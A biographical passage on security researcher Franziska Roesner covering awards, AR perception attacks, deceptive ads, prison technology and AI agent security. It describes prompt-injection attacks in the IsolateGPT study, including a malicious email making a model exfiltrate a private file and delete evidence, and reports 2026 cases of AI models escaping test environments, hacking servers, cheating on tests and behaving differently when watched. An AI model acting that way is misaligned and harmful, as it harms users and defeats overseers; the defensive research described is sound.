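Technology companies, including Google, Cisco and Meta (formerly Facebook), funded some of the lab's augmented reality research. Facebook gave Roesner and Kohno one award to test how new kinds of attack affect users (Facebook, 2020) and another for their work on securing platforms that run several applications at once (Facebook, 2021). The company said the 2020 awards would help its headset division understand and address the risks. The funding gave the researchers a way to reach the people who build the devices, but it also meant that a company whose products they might criticize was paying for part of the work.

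### Other awards

*MIT Technology Review* named Roesner, then 31, one of its 35 Innovators Under 35 in 2017, also for her work on augmented reality. In *35 Innovators Under 35*, Metz described how a hacker could add virtual dogs or pedestrians to a windshield display. She credited Roesner with recognizing such threats early, and her group with a prototype that can prevent an app from hiding real signs or people while the car is moving. Kohno had been on the list ten years earlier.

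Roesner's lab went further and called her the first computer scientist to analyze the risks of augmented reality. This gives her too much sole credit, since she did the early work with Kohno and Molnar. The lab's announcement also covered her research on web tracking and on secure email for journalists, which Metz did not mention.

The other two awards from 2017 were the Emerging Leader Award, which UT Austin's College of Natural Sciences gives to alumni, and a Google Security and Privacy Research Award. She received an Undergraduate Research Mentor Award in 2020 and a Google Research Scholar Award in 2022.

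Consumer Reports gave Roesner a fellowship for the Bad Ads Project, a study of how online advertising works, what ads contain and how they harm people. The aim was to improve advertising for users without taking away income that websites depend on. Roesner dates the fellowship to 2021, while Consumer Reports dates it to 2022. Neither explains the difference, but she may have counted from her selection and the organization from the start of the work.

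### Service and teaching

Roesner co-chaired the USENIX Security conference in 2020 and now sits on its steering committee. She also co-chaired Enigma, a USENIX conference with talks instead of research papers, in 2018 and 2019, and is on its steering committee. She is on the board of Discourse Labs.

At the University of Washington, she is affiliated with the Center for an Informed Public, which studies misinformation. She is also an adjunct professor in the Information School and the departments of Electrical & Computer Engineering and Human Centered Design & Engineering. "Adjunct" here means a second appointment for someone with a full post elsewhere in the university, not the part-time teaching job the word often means in the United States.

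In spring 2026, Roesner taught a course for doctoral students on the security of AI agents, which are systems built on language models that use tools and data to carry out tasks. The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab has scheduled a version of the course for spring 2027 in the Allen School's master's program for working professionals.

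## Research since 2014 and public statements on AI

Roesner's doctoral research was mostly about the data applications could take from people, such as photos, locations and browsing histories. Since 2014 she has also studied what technology shows people, and how it affects those who have little choice about using it. She has returned to the subject of permissions in her work on AI agents.

### Augmented reality that misleads the wearer

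Roesner's NSF grant funded research on apps that could endanger people through what they display. For example, a driving app might draw the wrong signal over a traffic sign and cause the driver to slam on the brakes. The headset may be working normally, because the attack targets the driver's perception, not the device. Researchers have also linked apps such as *Pokémon Go* to injuries and deaths, although nobody designed the game to cause harm.

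In 2023, Cheng, Tian and colleagues, including Roesner and Kohno, reported in *Exploring User Reactions and Mental Models Towards Perceptual Manipulation Attacks* how 21 people reacted to deliberate attacks of this kind. Participants sat at a computer and wore a headset that showed them the room through a camera taped to it. They did three tasks that measured reaction speed, sustained attention and focus. For most tasks, they practiced without the headset, then did the task with it on, first with no virtual content and then under attack. One attack was visual, one used sound, and one targeted their awareness of their surroundings. The researchers had told them the study was about the effects of wearing a headset and revealed the attacks only at the end.

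The attacks hurt participants' performance and produced the reactions that the researchers intended. Some participants also slowed down when no attack was taking place, and an attack could make later ones more effective. Participants came up with their own defenses, but these sometimes backfired. *Is It Real?* (2026), a later paper on similar attacks, highlights the study's finding that people mistook attacks for malfunctions. This is worrying because someone who thinks their headset is glitching has little reason to suspect the app.

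The participants were 20 to 28 years old, and most worked in technology. The researchers compared the attacks with an empty display, not with a harmless app, so some of the effect may have come from any virtual content being in view. *Is It Real?* also criticizes the study for using small, artificial tasks instead of realistic situations. Participants stayed seated for safety, so the results show that people are vulnerable but not how often a driver would brake for a false sign.

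### Deceptive and political advertising

Roesner's early tracking research measured which companies could follow people around the web. She and her students later studied the ads themselves. In January 2020 her team collected more than 55,000 ads from over 6,000 mainstream news sites and about 1,000 misinformation sites, according to UW News (2020). They then manually reviewed the ads on 100 of the most popular sites of each kind and found similar levels of problematic ads on both.

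The group also studied political ads around the 2020 US elections, looking for manipulative designs and other problems (Zeng, Wei and colleagues, 2021, *Polls, Clickbait, and Commemorative $2 Bills*). Yoshikawa and Roesner did a similar study for 2024 (*Exploring Political Ads on News and Media Websites*, 2025). They used software to visit 745 news and media sites several times from Atlanta, Seattle and Los Angeles, before and during the elections, and collected over 15,000 ads. At least 315 of these, about 2%, were political.

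Clickbait ads for political news were common, as in earlier research. These ads use sensational headlines to get clicks and can mislead people about politics even if no campaign paid for them. The sample of 315 ads was small to split between three cities and several dates, and only Atlanta was in a swing state. The study also left out social media, so it does not show how much deceptive political advertising people saw overall.

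### Technology in prisons and policing

Yael Eiger, the doctoral student who studies prison technology, taught in two Washington prisons for three years. She noticed that the technology her students used to contact people outside was "really inefficient, unusable, frustrating and expensive". Her observation led to three papers, with Roesner as senior author. The two discussed the papers in UW News' *Q&A* in October 2026.

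For a paper on communication, the researchers interviewed formerly incarcerated people and the loved ones of people still in prison. Many prisons provide tablets from companies such as Securus, which Eiger said "basically owns the market". Users pay for each message, even if it never arrives. Eiger described sending the same message to ten people and having only one or two receive it promptly, while others got it days later or the system rejected it without explanation. She cited reports that one in three families with an incarcerated member goes into debt to stay in touch. People in prison cannot switch to another service if theirs is bad.

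Another paper drew on workshops with people who had just left prison. Some of Eiger's students had used a pager before they went in and came out decades later to a world with AI. They needed to go online to apply for housing, jobs and food stamps, but many did not know how. They also often fell for scams by text, email and phone. Security advice usually assumes that readers know what a normal message or website looks like, but these people had never had the chance to learn.

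The remaining paper is about what companies sell to prisons and police. Eiger went to a trade expo, collected the advertising material and sorted the products into categories. She and her co-authors then examined some of the most pressing risks, including bias in AI products and threats to free speech and privacy rights. One product, AIDA, is a booth about six feet tall in which an incarcerated person talks to an AI chatbot instead of a caseworker.

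Interviews and workshops can show what goes wrong for people and why, but not how often it happens across the country. Advertising material shows what companies offer, but prisons may not buy those products, and the products may not work as advertised.

### Keeping AI apps apart

Roesner's work on AI agents began with apps that connect to a language model. Such an app consists mostly of a written description of what it does, plus a way to exchange data with an outside service. The system usually puts all the apps' descriptions and the user's conversations into the same text, which the model works from when it decides which apps to use and what data to give them.

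One app's text can therefore affect how the model handles another app. It can also contain instructions that the model follows as if they came from the user, an attack known as prompt injection. Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *IsolateGPT* with two invented ride-hailing apps. One app's text included an instruction to add $10 to its rival's fares, and the model followed it. In another test, a malicious email got the model to send the attacker a private document from the user's cloud drive and then delete the emails to hide the theft.

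Data can also leak without an attacker. The researchers gave a medical app a patient's name, email address and history of heart surgery, then asked a travel app to book a flight. The travel app's description called for "personal" information without specifying which details, so the model passed on the medical history too.

IsolateGPT, which the researchers first released as SecGPT, runs each app separately. It handles a request as follows:

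1. A trusted central program, the hub, receives the request and works out which app is needed.
2. The hub starts the app in a "spoke", a separate process with its own language model and memory. With the user's permission, it passes on the data needed for the task.
3. If the app needs another app's help, it asks the hub for a function, such as retrieving a file. The hub provides a fixed format for the request and the reply.
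4. The hub carries the messages between the two spokes, again with the user's permission. If the request does not fit the hub's original plan, the permission box includes a warning.
5. The user must also approve any action that cannot be undone, such as sending an email or making a purchase.

Ordinary code, not a language model, carries the messages between spokes, so an instruction hidden in a message cannot take control of that code. Users can also give lasting permission for some exchanges so that they don't have to answer the same question repeatedly.

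The team tested IsolateGPT against 1,598 attacks and compared it with VanillaGPT, a similar system without isolation that also used GPT-4. On VanillaGPT, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded, and many of the others failed because GPT-4 recognized them as malicious. On IsolateGPT, 7.6% of the attacks led to a permission request with a warning, and could succeed only if the user agreed. The researchers did not test how many users would agree. This is an important gap, since Roesner's doctoral research started from the problem that people click through permission requests.

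Isolation also cannot protect an app from an attack that stays within it. A malicious email could still take over the email app, although it could not reach the cloud drive without permission.

IsolateGPT did as well as VanillaGPT on ordinary tasks that used apps, but it was slower. The researchers reported that it took less than 30% longer on about three-quarters of the 103 test requests. The average delay varied with the number of apps.

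| Type of request | Number | VanillaGPT | IsolateGPT | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No apps | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | 10% |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s | 22% |
| Several apps that share data | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s | 99% |
| Several apps that do not need to share data | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s | 116% |

The headline figure looks good partly because 62 of the requests used one app or none. Requests that used several apps, for which isolation matters most, took about twice as long. Most of the extra time went on planning by each spoke's model. The test approved all permission requests automatically, so the times do not include a person reading and answering them, but it also started every spoke from scratch, which would not be necessary in regular use. In a sample of a tenth of the requests, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run.

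### Predicting what people would allow

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which Roesner and Kohno again co-authored, explored whether software could learn a person's preferences and answer permission requests for them. An agent may need dozens of pieces of data for its tasks, and people do not want to approve each one. Asking for everything at installation does not work either, because the data an agent will need is often unknown then.

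They asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data, with four options from "always share" to "never share". In five of the questions, the assistant also asked for data it did not need. Participants chose "always share" 56% of the time for entertainment data but only 22% for financial data.

Almost all participants (97%) also shared unnecessary data at least once. When they wrongly believed the assistant needed something, they shared it about 78% of the time. They were more careful with sensitive information and sometimes refused to give a Social Security or passport number even when the task required it.

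The researchers then built a prediction system that combined two methods. They gave a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, the person's earlier decisions and some facts about the person, such as their age and how much they valued privacy. A second program looked for people who had made similar choices, much as a streaming service does to recommend films, and its highest-confidence suggestions were also given to the language model.

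The combined system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. It would have shared 15.2% of the data that people had refused to share and withheld 14.8% of the data that they had agreed to share. A program that allowed every request would have been right 69% of the time. Without any of a person's earlier decisions, the system was only 66.9% accurate, but it did refuse many of the requests that people would have refused.

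A system that shares about one in seven pieces of data against someone's wishes makes too many mistakes if the data includes bank details. Accepting only the most confident predictions raised accuracy to 94.4%, but these covered just 26% of requests, and the user would have to answer the rest. Accuracy also varied from person to person. The system was right every time for about 13% of people, but only 49% of the time for someone who shared freely in some areas and refused in others.

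Using people's choices as the correct answers is also a problem, because the participants often shared data that the assistant did not need. A system that copied them perfectly would do the same, saving them effort without making them much safer. The researchers presented the system as a first exploration and did not run it in a working agent.

Other groups are working on the same problem. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and examined five commercial agents. The commercial agents tended to offer a choice between constant permission requests and AI safeguards that users could not always control. Most let people change permissions they had already given, but few of the research systems did. The models that Roesner and her colleagues tested are now well out of date. Newer ones might resist more attacks or predict preferences better, but developers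 still have to choose between interrupting people and deciding for them.

### Public statements on AI

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI models had escaped from test environments, reached the internet and hacked other companies' servers. The two companies had been testing the models' hacking skills at the time, according to the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026). In September a departing Anthropic researcher estimated a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years, Tom's Hardware reported in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

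That month, UW News' *Q&A* (2026) asked Roesner and four other University of Washington researchers how alarming they found the hacks. Roesner found them "somewhat alarming" because companies were building complex, connected systems and seemingly running them "without much in the way of standard safeguards and auditing", not because of "an anthropomorphized runaway AI". She said the results would not surprise security experts, but that people were sensationalizing them as AI risk.

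In May 2024 Roesner joined Kohno, the law professor Ryan Calo, and Cindy Cohn and Jacob Hoffman-Andrews of the EFF on a panel called *The Model Hacker?*, which the UW Tech Policy Lab hosted with two other organizations. The panel discussed what counts as hacking when the target is an AI system, and the legal problems this creates for researchers. In October 2026 the Allen School interviewed Roesner and Sewoong Oh, who works on privacy and on making machine learning secure, about security, privacy and safety, one of the school's "grand challenges" (White, 2026, *Q&A*). The school describes the challenge in *Security, Privacy & Safety* as a matter of design, law and policy as well as technology.

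Roesner's colleagues in the September Q&A had different concerns. Noah Smith, the university's vice provost for AI, was closest to her view. He said the public did not know enough about "the cage the beast was in", and pointed to Anthropic's finding that its models' behavior depended heavily on their tools, access and experimental setup. Aylin Caliskan said people should expect unforeseen problems whenever such a system can interact with other complex systems. Calo was suspicious of the timing and wondered whether OpenAI wanted its models to seem as scary as Anthropic's, but still found the behavior concerning.

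Chirag Shah was more worried. He partly agreed with critics who say AI companies use frightening predictions to distract people from existing harms. But he thought the security threats were also real, could be more devastating, and might leave no time to react.

The view that contrasted most with Roesner's was that of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank in Washington, D.C. It treated the escapes as a sign of misalignment, meaning that models pursue goals their developers did not intend. It cited British government tests in which every leading model cheated or tried to, and research in which models behaved differently when tested. In its view, better safeguards would help but would not fix the underlying problem.

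Both explanations have some support. Weak safeguards explain how the models escaped, but not fully why they attacked outside companies. CNAS also wrote that OpenAI apparently did not know its models had escaped, which fits Roesner's complaint about auditing. The disagreement matters most for future models, because if they become better at finding ways around safeguards, standard security practices may not be enough even if companies follow them.

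IsolateGPT has a similar limit. Its designers were mainly defending against untrusted apps, and they assumed that the language model could make mistakes or be successfully attacked but did not intend harm. A model that tried to escape would break that assumption, although having ordinary code control what each app can reach would still help.

People also disagreed about who should set the rules. The security expert interviewed by the Harvard Gazette saw the incidents as a reason for regulation that balances safety with the speed of development. OpenAI and Anthropic had supported a call for governments to coordinate a way to slow risky advances, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). Both companies had paused some of their work and resumed it after adding safeguards, but a company that pauses alone risks falling behind its competitors. Calo questioned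 who really benefits when companies write their own codes of conduct, as the UW Tech Policy Lab noted that September.
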